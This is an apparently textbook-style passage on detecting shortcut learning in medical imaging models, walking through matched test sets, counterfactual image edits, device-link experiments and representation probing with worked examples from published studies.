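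Inoshita, Hisayama and colleagues (2026), in *SatoyamaCT*, carried out several such checks on 12,642 cropped camera-trap pictures from three regions of Japan. They left out each region in turn and measured accuracy on the five most common species. It was 0.839 in Mie and 0.816 in Shizuoka, but only 0.593 in Wakayama. They then examined possible reasons:

- **Type of recording.** Mie supplied photographs and the other regions video. With video alone, Wakayama still scored 0.531 and Shizuoka 0.836.
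- **Labels.** Two experts labelled a sample of the video pictures independently. Their agreement, measured on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.690 for Wakayama and 0.666 for Shizuoka, so less consistent labels do not explain the gap.
- **Choice of model.** Four different models all did worst in Wakayama, by 16 to 27 percentage points compared with the average of the other two regions.
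- **Camera position.** When the researchers trained on some Wakayama cameras and tested on another, accuracy ranged from 0.472 to 0.760.

Inoshita and colleagues conclude that the gap comes from the regional data rather than from a weak model. The last check suggests that unfamiliarity with the region is only part of the problem, since training on other Wakayama cameras often helped little. The mix of species also differed, with mostly raccoon dogs in Mie and mostly deer and wild boar in Wakayama. The model confidently mistook several less common Wakayama animals for deer. All of these results could arise without shortcut learning, though the checks don't rule it out.

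Finally, a model can rank patients correctly at a new site and still give them the wrong probabilities. A model trained at Mount Sinai, where a third of the X-rays showed pneumonia, will tend to overestimate the risk at a hospital where 1% do. The difference in prevalence alone can cause this error. The AUC doesn't reveal it, so the tester should also compare predicted risks with observed frequencies.

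### When there is no drop

A model can still score well at a new site because the same shortcut works there. For example, chest tubes accompany collapsed lungs in many hospitals, so a model that relies on the tubes could score well in all of them. A study of COVID-19 X-rays, discussed later, found that shortcuts can carry over to new hospitals. Testing at more sites doesn't help if they all share the practice that creates the shortcut.

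Easier cases at the new site can also hide a drop in performance. Zech and colleagues point out that a model trained on noisy labels may score higher on an external test set in which a doctor has selected clear examples of ill and healthy patients. If a shortcut the model relied on is missing at the new site, the two effects may cancel out. Comparing the model with one trained at the new site can reveal this, as it did for the NIH model at Mount Sinai.

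The tester should therefore choose external sites based on how they differ from the training sites. If the audit identified the portable scanner as a risk, for example, a useful site would scan both stable and very sick patients in bed. If no suitable site will share its data, the shuffling method from the previous section gives a rough estimate of external performance, but it cannot replace an external test.

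## Testing on matched and stratified patients

A drop in performance at a new hospital is hard to explain because so much changes at once. A more targeted test uses patients from the original hospitals, chosen so that the suspected cue no longer predicts the label. If the trained model relies on the cue, its score should fall. In *matching*, the tester pairs each ill patient with a healthy one (a *control*) who has the same value of the cue. In *stratification*, the tester divides the test set into groups (*strata*) of patients with the same value of the cue and scores the model within each group.

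### Building the test set

In the first section's example, Hospital A had 300 ill and 700 healthy patients, and Hospital B had 20 ill and 980 healthy ones. To match on hospital, the tester keeps all 320 ill patients and selects 300 healthy ones from A and 20 from B. Half the selected patients from each hospital are now ill, so knowing the hospital no longer helps predict illness. For comparison, the tester also combines the same 320 ill patients with 320 healthy ones drawn at random, about 133 from A and 187 from B. This second set is the same size, but hospital and illness are still linked in it.

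The table gives the AUCs of two hypothetical models. One identifies only the hospital. The other ranks everyone at A above everyone at B, and within each hospital it ranks an ill patient above a healthy one 80% of the time.

| Model uses | Random controls | Matched controls | Within each hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital only | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Hospital and some signs of illness | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

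The second model's drop from 0.89 to 0.76 shows that it relies on the hospital. Its matched score is below 0.80 because the matched set still contains pairs of patients from different hospitals, and the model ranks only half of those pairs correctly. The score within each hospital is therefore a better measure of how well the model detects illness.

With real data, the procedure has four steps:

1. **Choose the variables.** The audit supplies the candidates. The tester leaves out any that the model may legitimately use, judged by the criteria in the second section.
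2. **Select the controls.** Exact matching requires a control to agree with the ill patient on every variable. With many variables, few such controls exist, so the tester may instead take the most similar one available. Gower's distance, a common measure of similarity, averages the differences across variables and can combine numbers, such as age, with categories, such as scanner.
3. **Check the balance.** Each variable should now be about equally common among ill and healthy patients. A significance test can miss a real imbalance in a small sample, so the tester should also look at the size of the differences. A stricter check is to predict the label from all the matching variables together, which should give an AUC near 0.5.
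4. **Compare with a random subsample of the same size.** Any difference between the two scores beyond random variation then comes from the matching and not from the smaller test set.

Matching usually raises the share of ill patients in the test set. This doesn't systematically affect the AUC, but it does affect measures such as the share of the model's alarms that are correct.

### Hip fractures at Mount Sinai

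In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues ran this test on hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, one of the hospital systems in the pneumonia study. They trained a model on 17,587 X-rays and tested it on 5,970 from other patients. About 3% of the X-rays showed a fracture, and the model detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78.

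The researchers then used the same method to predict 19 other variables from the X-rays. Five described the patient: age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall. The other 14 concerned the hospital's procedures, such as the scanner it used, the department and how urgently the doctor had ordered the image. They could predict every variable better than chance, with an AUC of 1.00 for the scanner model and 0.79 for the urgency of the order.

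The hospital variables also predicted fractures without the image. A classifier that used only the variables available when the X-ray was taken reached an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve it.

Badgeley and colleagues built four smaller test sets to find out whether the image model relied on these variables. Each set contained the same 207 X-rays with fractures and about as many without.

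| X-rays without a fracture | Size of test set | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5,970 | 0.78 |
| Random selection | 416 | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 405 | 0.76 |
| Matched on all five patient variables | 416 | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 411 | 0.52 |

The model scored almost the same on the random selection as on the full test set, so the smaller sample size did not cause the later drops. Matching on age and sex also made little difference. Many testers would have stopped there and might have concluded that the model was sound.

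The drop to 0.67 reflects more than the patient variables, because matching on symptoms also evened out the odds of fracture on the two most common scanners. Staff may have sent patients with different symptoms to different machines. In the last test set, the model did no better than chance, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58. The uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than this interval suggests, because the 411 X-rays came from 186 patients and images of the same patient tend to resemble each other.

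Badgeley and colleagues conclude that the model predicted fractures indirectly, through the patient and hospital variables. The results support this, but the model had little chance of learning to detect fractures directly. The researchers had shrunk every image to 299 × 299 pixels and then summarised it in ten numbers, which may have erased fine fracture lines. They also had only 572 X-rays with fractures for training.

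A better detector can pass the test. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on a model that Gale and colleagues had developed in Adelaide, and the model scored 0.99 with both random and matched controls. Gale and colleagues had trained it on about twice as many images, with a higher share of fractures, and had cropped each image to the hip joint at much higher resolution. The Adelaide records contained fewer variables to match on, so the test was less strict. Still, a shortcut through an unrecorded variable would have to separate fractures from healthy hips almost perfectly to produce a score of 0.99 by itself.

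Badgeley and colleagues also simulated a doctor using an image model that already relies on patient information. The simulated doctor combined the model's output with the patient variables as if the two were independent evidence. This gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on the image and the patient variables together. The loss is small, but it supports the earlier concern about counting a patient's age twice.

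### Comparing patients within strata

Stratification is simpler when the tester suspects a single cue. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) used it to examine a network that detected collapsed lungs in the NIH chest X-rays. A radiologist recorded which patients had a chest drain, the tube used to treat a collapsed lung. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

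In the test set, 80% of the collapsed lungs already had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected patients whom doctors had diagnosed and treated. The network did worst on untreated patients, for whom a missed diagnosis is most dangerous.

The network's alarms were also more precise for X-rays with a drain, where 90% were correct, than for those without one, where 60% were. This second gap is weaker evidence of a shortcut. If collapsed lungs are more common among patients with drains, alarms for those patients will more often be correct even if the network ignores the drain.

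The gap in AUC could also arise because cases with and without a drain may differ in how visible the collapse is. To separate the explanations, a tester could compare patients who have a drain but no collapsed lung, such as those having fluid drained, with similar patients who have no drain. If the network relies on drains, it should give the patients with drains higher scores.

In cancer pathology, the suspected cue is often a real property of the tumour. Dawood and colleagues at the University of Warwick studied models that predict *biomarkers*, such as gene mutations that guide treatment, from microscope images of tumours, and published their results in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2026. They analysed more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers, according to the university's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting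 true biology*.

Mutations in a gene called BRAF, for example, often occur together with microsatellite instability (MSI), a defect in how a tumour repairs its DNA. A model can therefore appear to detect BRAF mutations when it is detecting MSI. Such a model should do much worse at telling mutated from unmutated tumours when all of them have MSI. The Warwick announcement reports that accuracy "fell substantially" within groups such as MSI-positive tumours or high-grade breast cancers, but doesn't give the size of the drop.

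A fall like this may not be due entirely to shortcut learning. Tumours of the same grade resemble each other more than tumours in general do, so even a model that used only the right signal might separate them less accurately. A comparison with a simple baseline is easier to interpret. For certain biomarkers, the models scored just over 80%, while tumour grade alone scored around 75%. Pathologists already assess grade, so in those tasks the models added about five percentage points to what a simple rule based on it could achieve.

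### Detecting COVID-19 from the voice

By July 2022, 93 published papers had reported evidence that software could detect COVID-19 from recordings of people's voices, breathing or coughs, and 44 of them reported performance above 0.90. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, as part of the British government's pandemic response. They collected recordings from 67,842 people with laboratory test results, of whom 23,514 were infected.

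The participants came through two channels. One was NHS Test and Trace, which mostly tested people with symptoms, and the other was REACT, a survey of randomly chosen people. Pigoli, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Design and Analysis for Robust Machine Learning*, counted the participants up to November 2021:

| | Infected | Not infected |
|---|---|---|
| Test and Trace | 13,035 | 962 |
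| REACT | 164 | 22,857 |

Predicting infection from the recruitment channel alone would give an AUC of 0.97 on these participants. A voice model cannot detect the channel directly, but it may pick up a cough or hoarseness, and far more people recruited through Test and Trace had symptoms. The median age of infected participants was also 12 years lower than that of uninfected participants.

Coppock and colleagues used exact matching. According to the 2022 preprint of *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, each infected person in the matched test set was paired with an uninfected person of the same gender and ten-year age band, recruited through the same channel. Both also gave the same answers on six health variables, including cough, sore throat and asthma. Matching left 907 people in each group.

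The table shows the AUCs of the study's transformer, a type of neural network, for each kind of recording.

| Recording | Random split | Designed test set | Matched test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken sentence | 0.846 | 0.800 | 0.619 |
| Three coughs | 0.809 | 0.750 | 0.577 |
| One cough | 0.790 | 0.742 | 0.561 |
| Exhalation | 0.750 | 0.701 | 0.581 |

The drop from 0.800 on the designed test set to 0.619 on the matched set is large, and it is a fairer measure of the effect of matching than the drop from 0.846 to 0.619 that Coppock and colleagues emphasise. The same trained network produced the scores of 0.800 and 0.619, while the 0.846 came from a network with different training data. The matching also worked as intended, because a rule that predicted infection from the presence of any symptom had an AUC of 0.85 among all participants and 0.50 in the matched set.

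Retraining on matched data raised the AUC for the spoken sentence on the matched test set only slightly, to 0.635, but the matched training set was much smaller than the original one.

A model that only detects symptoms from the voice adds little, because patients can report their symptoms in a questionnaire. Coppock and colleagues therefore also compared the voice network with a model that used only symptoms and personal details. They built a test set to resemble the general population, in which 65% of infected and 20% of uninfected people had symptoms. The symptom model scored 0.757, the voice network 0.733, and a combination of the two 0.787. The voice may add a little information to symptoms and personal details, though some of the gain could come from other confounders.

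The voice network's 0.733 in this population also shows why a matched score poorly predicts performance in use. Huang (2016), in *Evaluating and comparing biomarkers*, warns that ignoring how researchers selected the controls can bias estimates of accuracy. Weighting each person by the inverse of their chance of selection can correct this by making the sample represent the original population again. A tester looking for shortcuts should report the matched AUC without these weights, because they would restore the link that matching removed.

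### When matching misleads

Matching can also remove part of the intended signal. Epidemiologists call one form of this *overmatching*. According to *Methodologic considerations in the design and analysis of nested case-control studies*, matching on a variable related to the factor under study selects controls who resemble the cases in that factor too, which biases the result towards no effect.

If a tester matches pneumonia patients with controls who have the same fever and low oxygen level, many of those controls will have other lung diseases that look like pneumonia on an X-ray. A good model would then score lower because the task is harder. As with external tests, radiologists can check for this by reading cases from both the matched and unmatched sets.

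The risk was smaller in the hip study. Controls who had fallen and were in pain still had unbroken hips, which the Adelaide model easily recognised. Coppock and colleagues deliberately matched on symptoms to find out whether the voice revealed anything beyond them.

Using unmatched controls can also bias results. *Methodologic considerations in the design and analysis of nested case-control studies* cites simulations in which a variable was linked to both the illness and the factor under study. Random controls produced a larger bias than matched ones, in the opposite direction. The simulations concerned odds ratios rather than AUCs, but they are a good reason to report scores on random and matched controls side by side.

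Matching can also leave too few patients. Each additional yes-or-no variable can double the number of strata, and a stratum with only ill or only healthy patients is useless for matching. In the COVID-19 data, the recruitment channel was the main limit on the number of pairs. The counts above allow at most 962 pairs from Test and Trace and 164 from REACT, or 1,126 in total, before matching on the other variables reduces the number. Coppock and colleagues left the channel out when they matched their training data, which let them keep 2,599 pairs.

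A tester can estimate in advance how many patients the test needs. If a model is no better than chance, the standard error of its AUC on *m* ill and *n* healthy patients is approximately:

SE = √((m + n + 1) / (12mn))

The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score. That is about 0.06 with 200 patients in each group and about 0.18 with 20. A stratum with 20 ill and 20 healthy patients is therefore too small to distinguish a useless model from one with an AUC of 0.65.

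Small strata cause the same problem for other measures. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the fractures in the Adelaide model's test by type. The model found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. There were 38 subtle fractures, so the true figure for them could plausibly lie between about 77% and 96%. The difference was statistically significant. It shows that a model can pass a matched test and still be weaker on the cases where doctors most need help.

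Keeping more than one control for each case saves data. *Web-Based Genome-Wide Association Study Identifies Two Novel Loci*, a study of the genetics of Parkinson disease, divided its participants into 20 groups by sex and age and gave each group roughly the same ratio of patients to controls. This preserved 21,640 controls for 3,380 patients, more than six per patient. Badgeley and colleagues kept only one control per fracture, which discarded about 96% of the X-rays without fractures. More controls would have narrowed their confidence intervals somewhat, though the 207 fractures would still have limited precision.

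Matching also cannot control for an unrecorded variable unless it correlates with a recorded one. Badgeley and colleagues point out that the largest public X-ray collections lack scanner settings and hospital-process variables, so outside researchers could not repeat the full hip test on them. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) makes a similar point about stratification, which misses failures caused by image properties absent from clinical records.

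Coppock and colleagues tested whether unrecorded variables explained the AUC of 0.62 that remained after matching. In one experiment, they used a simpler classifier with an AUC of 0.60 on the matched set and replaced each infected person's recording with the most similar recording from an uninfected person. Since none of the recordings now came from an infected person, they reasoned that any remaining success must come from something other than COVID-19, such as background noise or an unreported symptom. The AUC fell to 0.55, still above the 0.50 expected by chance, which suggests that some confounding remained. However, the most similar uninfected person might have had another infection that sounds like COVID-19, so part of a real signal could have survived the replacement. Coppock and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive.

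## Changing the suspected cue in the input

Even carefully matched patients differ in ways that nobody recorded. A tester can avoid this problem by comparing each case with an edited copy of itself. If only the suspected cue has changed and the model's output changes too, the model relies on the cue. Veitch and colleagues' definition of invariance requires this kind of copy, a second image of the same patient that differs in one respect. *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025) builds on that idea with a statistical test of whether a model's predictions depend on attributes such as demographics.

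### The procedure

The test has five steps:

1. **Choose one cue from the audit.** The easiest cues to test are those that the tester can change without touching the intended signal, such as a marker in the corner of an X-ray.
2. **Edit it in both directions.** The tester adds the cue to cases that lack it and removes it from cases that have it. If the model relies on the cue, the two edits should move its output in opposite directions.
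3. **Measure the change in log odds.** For a predicted probability *q*, the odds are q / (1 − q), and the log odds are their natural logarithm. A rise from 98% to 99.5% looks minor, but it multiplies the odds by four.
4. **Make control edits.** The tester makes equally large changes to irrelevant parts of the same case.
5. **Compare the effects.** If *r* of *n* control edits change the output more than the real edit does, the p-value is (r + 1) / (n + 1).

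Control edits are necessary because a network can react to any change in the input. A pasted rectangle, for example, adds edges and covers whatever was underneath. If a thousand other rectangles of the same size barely change the output, pasting alone cannot explain the marker's effect.

### Markers and shoulders in COVID-19 X-rays

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee; preprint 2020, *Nature Machine Intelligence* 2021) applies this test to networks for detecting COVID-19. Early in the pandemic, many researchers took positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another. In such data, any consistent difference between the sources predicts the label perfectly.

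DeGrave and colleagues deliberately copied this approach. Their first data set combined positive cases from a collection of 408 X-rays from scientific publications and websites with negative cases from the 112,120 NIH images. Their second, from the Valencia region of Spain, combined positive cases from a collection of 1,596 images from several hospitals with negative cases from PadChest, which covers a single hospital.

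Networks trained on the first data set did well on held-back images but lost half their predictive performance on the second. Networks trained on the Spanish data also did well internally and poorly on the other data set, although the researchers had expected the Spanish data to contain fewer misleading links because it all came from one region. The two Spanish collections still differed in their hospitals and dates.

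DeGrave and colleagues tested three other explanations for the drop:

- **The network was too complex.** A simpler network and a logistic regression lost as much performance.
- **The network had too many tasks.** It learned 14 other chest findings alongside COVID-19. Training it on a single label did not help.
- **The label meant different things.** Published X-rays probably show visible disease more often, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. The drop persisted when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

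Harder cases in one data set also cannot fully explain the results, because performance fell in both directions. That left misleading links as the best explanation, but the researchers still had to identify which cues the networks used.

They began with heatmaps from attribution methods, which have reliability problems, but used them only to suggest cues to edit. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also laterality markers, arrows, the edges of the image and the shoulders.

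DeGrave and colleagues then trained two generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. These networks changed the opacity of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they often changed markers and image borders too. The COVID-19 models reliably assigned the altered images to the new category. Because the lungs and the markers had changed together, the researchers could not tell from this result which cue the models used, so they edited individual features by hand.

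The researchers swapped the laterality markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. In a separate test, they moved the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners, where shoulders usually appeared in the positive X-rays. For each edit, they made 1,000 control edits with random patches of the same size. The table shows odds, converted from the published log odds, and the number of control edits that had a larger effect, calculated from the p-values.

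| Edit | Change in log odds | Odds of COVID-19 | Control edits with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker from the negative image, placed on the positive one | −5.63 | divided by about 280 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Marker from the positive image, placed on the negative one | +13.85 | multiplied by about 1 million | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders moved up in a negative image | +6.57 | multiplied by about 700 | 4 of 1,000 |

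Multiplying the odds by a million would raise a probability of one in a million to about 50%. The marker swap is especially convincing because it moved the output in opposite directions, which an unusual bright object in the image would not explain. The shoulder edit went in only one direction, so the evidence for it is weaker.

However, these figures describe individual images. A p-value based on 1,000 patches shows that the marker had an unusually strong effect on the output for that image, but not how many patients' results depend on markers. A tester should repeat the swap on many pairs and report how often it changes the diagnosis. They should also do this on several networks, because chance in training can produce different models. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and colleagues eventually audited hundreds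 of variants of their model.

### Shortcuts that carry over to other hospitals

The half of the performance that remained on the other data set may have come from cues other than signs of disease. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to predict the patient's sex and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, and these networks also worked well on the other data set. The difference in positioning between positive and negative X-rays also appeared in both data sets. A COVID-19 model could therefore still use all three cues at a new hospital where they correlate with the disease.

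The researchers infer that only a minority of their models' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19, because half of it was lost in external testing and an unmeasured share of the rest came from cues that carried over. Showing that a network can recognise sex does not prove that the COVID-19 models used it. Still, the shoulder edit suggests that the models used at least one cue that an external test might miss. Editing a cue can expose such a shortcut even when the cue is also present at the new hospital.

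### Surgical ink on skin lesions

*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler, Fink and colleagues, 2019) is an early example of testing a model by inserting a cue. The model was a melanoma network approved as a medical device in Europe, and the cue was gentian violet, a purple dye that doctors use to mark skin before surgery. Doctors are more likely to mark lesions that worry them, so the dye may appear more often with cancers than with harmless lesions in training photographs.

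Winkler and colleagues tested the network on three sets of images with 130 lesions each and found that ink markings on the skin raised its melanoma scores for harmless moles. Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019) reports that specificity, the share of harmless lesions that the network correctly clears, dropped significantly. More patients would therefore have a harmless mole removed.

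In the audit of HAM10000, ink markings ranked last among the four attributes of concern. The approved network had different training data, so a low rank in one collection is no reason to skip the test for a model trained on another. A useful control would be to add a mark of the same size in a colour that doctors don't use. If this mark also raised the scores, the network might be reacting to any unfamiliar object on the skin.

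### Generating the same case from another site

A tester can edit a marker by hand, but simulating a different scanner or a different sex means changing the whole image. This requires a *generative model*, which learns to produce realistic images. The result is a *counterfactual*, an estimate of how a patient's image would have looked if one attribute had been different.

Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, follow a standard method with three steps. They treat an image *x* as the product of known attributes *a*, such as the patient's age and the device, and of everything else about that image, *u*:

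x = f(a, u)

The generative model first estimates *u* from the real image and its attributes. The tester then changes one attribute, so that *a* becomes *a′*, and the generative model produces x′ = f(a′, u), which should show the same patient with only that attribute and its effects changed. The tester gives both images to the diagnostic model and compares the outputs.

*Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) used a diffusion model to edit pacemakers and chest drains in X-rays and ruler marks in skin images. On their project page, the researchers report that they measured more severe shortcut learning when the cue and label were more strongly linked in the training data. A valid test of reliance on a cue should show this pattern.

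Vigneshwaran, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Shortcut Utilization in Deep Learning Disease Classification through Counterfactual Analysis*, tested whether a network for detecting Parkinson disease used the site where a brain scan was taken. The site classifiers that Souza and colleagues trained could not show this. The new study used scans of 426 patients and 409 healthy people from nine sites.

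An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Improved multi-site Parkinson’s disease classification using neuroimaging data with counterfactual inference* (2024), estimates how the features of a brain scan would look if another site had taken the scan. It uses a *normalizing flow*, a reversible function that converts data into simple random noise and back. The function can therefore recover *u* from a scan's features and then generate new features with a different site.

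In the 2026 study, Vigneshwaran and colleagues used a generative model to remove the effect of site or sex from the activations in the network's penultimate layer, the numbers from which it computes the diagnosis. They did not alter the scan itself. The next section covers other changes made inside a model.

Removing site lowered the AUC from 0.74 to 0.65, a loss of more than a third of the network's 0.24 advantage over chance. Removing sex changed the AUC by only 0.004, so removing an attribute does not always lower performance. But sex is an imperfect control, because the activations may differ more among the nine sites than between the sexes. A closer control would remove an irrelevant component of the activations as large as the one removed for site. And if some sites had patients with more advanced disease, removing site may also have removed some genuine signs of it.

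### When the edit itself misleads

An edit can introduce unintended changes. Random patches control for the edges of a pasted rectangle, but a generative model can alter every pixel. Xing and colleagues' model works on a compressed version of the X-ray, and they acknowledge that it cannot recover detail lost in compression. If that detail included a faint fracture line, its loss alone could lower the diagnostic model's output. A suitable control is to regenerate the image with its original attributes and compare the edited image with this version instead of the original.

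Editing the cue can also change signs of disease in the image. When Xing and colleagues switched the direction from which an X-ray appeared to have been taken, a separate classifier detected the new direction in 99.6% of the images. The patient's sex and pleural effusion status should have stayed the same, but sex matched the original in 94.8% of the images and effusion status in only 72.6%. Three other generative methods scored between 70.6% and 76.2% on effusion status.

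The classifier also makes mistakes on real X-rays, so not all of those mismatches mean that the edit added or removed fluid. A tester needs to compare the mismatch rate with the classifier's error rate on unedited images. An even better check is to ask radiologists to look for the disease in both versions without telling them which one was edited.

Generative models can make unwanted changes because they learn associations from their own training data. If most patients with chest drains in those data have a collapsed lung, a model that removes the drain may also make the lung look healthier. The diagnostic model would then correctly lower its score for a collapsed lung, and the tester would wrongly conclude that it relied on the drain.

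Counterfactual brain scans are particularly difficult to generate. Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of 3D Counterfactual Brain MRI Generation*, attribute this to scarce data, the brain's complex structure and the lack of a standard way to evaluate results. Stanley, Vigneshwaran and colleagues address the last problem with synthetic scans for which the correct counterfactual is known. They tested two leading generative models on these scans and found ways in which the models fail. Testers can sometimes avoid generated images by changing the real conditions, for example by photographing a mole before and after marking the skin, or by scanning a volunteer on two machines.

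If swapping a marker has no effect, the model may still rely on another feature that indicates the same site. In the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, many image regions other than the marker indicated the hospital.

### Varying the link when the cue cannot be edited

Some site artefacts are spread too widely to remove cleanly. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in photoacoustic imaging, which sends laser pulses into tissue and records the ultrasound the tissue emits as it absorbs the light. The study used calf images of 295 people, some healthy and some with peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs. The images came from two devices of the same model.

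After the researchers corrected for broken sensors, electrical noise and differences in depth, a network still identified the device with an AUC of 1.0. It reached 0.98 from just a 3 × 3 millimetre patch of tissue when it had the images from all the laser wavelengths.

Bender and colleagues therefore left the device's traces in the images and varied their link with the disease in the training data. Every training set contained 96 people, 48 from each device, and half of the 96 were ill. The researchers changed only how many of the ill people came from each device. They measured the link with the *phi coefficient*, φ, which is 0 when device and disease are unrelated, 1 when all the ill people come from device 1 and all the healthy ones from device 2, and −1 when the reverse is true.

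With these group sizes, the number of ill people from device 1 is 24(1 + φ). The table lists the positive levels of φ and the AUC from knowing only the device, calculated with the first section's formula.

| φ | Ill people, device 1 | Ill people, device 2 | AUC from device alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 of 48 | 24 of 48 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 30 of 48 | 18 of 48 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 36 of 48 | 12 of 48 | 0.75 |
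| 0.75 | 42 of 48 | 6 of 48 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 48 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 1.00 |

For each of nine levels from −1 to 1, the researchers trained five networks and averaged their predictions. They tested all the networks on the same 64 people, with equal numbers of ill and healthy people from each device. To measure reliance on the device, they calculated how much *sensitivity* (the share of ill people found) and specificity differed between the two devices. A model that ignored the device should show differences near 0.

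The networks showed no notable difference at φ = 0. Bias was already evident at φ = 0.25 and −0.25, and it grew as the link became stronger. At φ = 1 and −1, both differences reached their maximum size of 1, so the networks classified everyone from one device as ill and everyone from the other as healthy.

The result at 0.25 is the most relevant to practice, because a link of that size can easily arise by accident. With a link that weak, the device alone would give an AUC of 0.63, well below the roughly 0.77 that the researchers report for detecting the disease. A shortcut can therefore bias a network even when it predicts the label less well than the true signal. Bender and colleagues suggest that this happened because the device was much easier to recognise than the disease. A weak link might be less harmful if the artefact were subtler or the diagnosis easier.

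Their method also lets a tester estimate how an existing model would perform if the link in the test data were different, without collecting new cases. The tester measures sensitivity separately on each device and reweights the results. If the test set has equal numbers from each device and equal numbers of ill and healthy people, the formula is:

Sensitivity(φ) = (1 + φ)/2 × sensitivity on device 1 + (1 − φ)/2 × sensitivity on device 2

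Specificity works the same way with the two weights exchanged. If a model calls everyone from device 1 ill and everyone from device 2 healthy, the average of its sensitivity and specificity is 100% at φ = 1, 50% at φ = 0 and 0% at φ = −1. For a model that ignores the device, the average stays about the same at every φ. The networks that Bender and colleagues trained at φ = −0.5 scored well when the test data had the same link or a stronger one, and steadily worse as the link weakened and reversed. Networks trained without a link had stable scores.

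The study is small, with 16 people in the test set for each combination of device and health status, so one person changes a sensitivity or specificity by about six percentage points. The two devices were different versions of the same model, and two devices of the same version might differ less. A second type of network showed the same pattern, so the result does not depend on one architecture.

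Balancing the training data removed the bias but not all information about the device. At φ = 0, the networks still encoded the device in their early and middle layers, apparently with little effect on the diagnosis.

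## Changing how strongly the model encodes the cue

A network can encode a site artefact without using it, as the photoacoustic networks did, so a tester who finds one in a model must still check whether it affects the output. One way is to train many versions of the model that encode the artefact to different degrees, and see whether their errors change with the strength of the encoding.

### Reading the site from the representation

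Testers measure encoding by *probing*. They run cases through the trained model, record each representation, and train a simple classifier, the *probe*, to predict the site from the representations. They leave the model unchanged and score the probe on patients it has not seen. The score indicates how much of the images' information about the site the model's representation retains, unlike the score of a site classifier trained on raw images, which indicates how much the images contain.

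A probe's score has to be compared with other scores to be interpreted. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* probed a network that detects pleural effusion to see whether it encoded age. The probe's average error was 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 years for guessing the average age for every patient and 6.4 years for a network trained from the start to predict age. The effusion network therefore encoded some information about age, but much less than the X-rays contain.

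A model can encode a cue without relying on it. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, where *h₁* is the size of an opacity and *h₂* is 0 for Hospital A and 1 for Hospital B. A probe can read the hospital perfectly from *h₂*. The hospital affects the output if the model computes its score as 3*h₁* + 2*h₂*, but not if it computes 3*h₁* + 0*h₂*. The probe's result is the same in both cases.

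Like a site classifier, a probe can predict the hospital from the illness, so the tester should run it separately on ill and healthy patients. A simple probe may also miss information that a more flexible one would detect.

*SHORTKIT-ML* is free software that combines more than 20 methods for detecting shortcuts, including probes. The paper tested 13 that need only the model's representations, not access to the rest of the model. On artificial representations with no shortcut, three of the 13 always reported one. Requiring at least seven methods to agree eliminated these false alarms.

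On chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, five of the 13 methods flagged age, but three of those always report a shortcut, so only two of the ten more trustworthy methods detected anything. The software also defines a shortcut as information about an attribute beyond what the label explains. This definition covers what the model encodes, so even if every method reported a shortcut, that would not show that the model relies on it. The software's medical tests covered sex, age and race, but not site.

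### Shortcut testing, step by step

Shortcut testing, or ShorT, links encoding to a model's behaviour. It has five steps:

1. **Add a second output.** The network already has a shared part that produces the representation and an output that predicts the disease. The tester adds an output that predicts the attribute, such as age, from the same representation.
2. **Scale its gradient.** A *gradient* gives the direction in which to change the network's parameters to affect a loss. Training changes the shared part to reduce L_disease + *s* × L_attribute, where the two terms are the losses of the two outputs. A positive *s* makes the representation hold more information about the attribute, a negative *s* makes it hold less, and *s* = 0 gives ordinary training for the disease.
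3. **Train many models.** The study used 25 values of *s* and five random starting points for each, which gave 125 models per experiment.
4. **Measure the encoding.** For each model, the tester freezes the shared part and trains a new probe.
5. **Compare encoding with group differences.** The tester measures how much performance differs between groups of patients and checks whether the difference grows as the encoding gets stronger.

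The last step applies the study's amended definition of a shortcut, an effect that harms fairness without considerably improving performance. The user decides how much improvement is considerable and sets a minimum performance level. The chest X-ray analysis excluded models with an AUC below 0.8, because a model that performs equally badly for everyone can appear fair.

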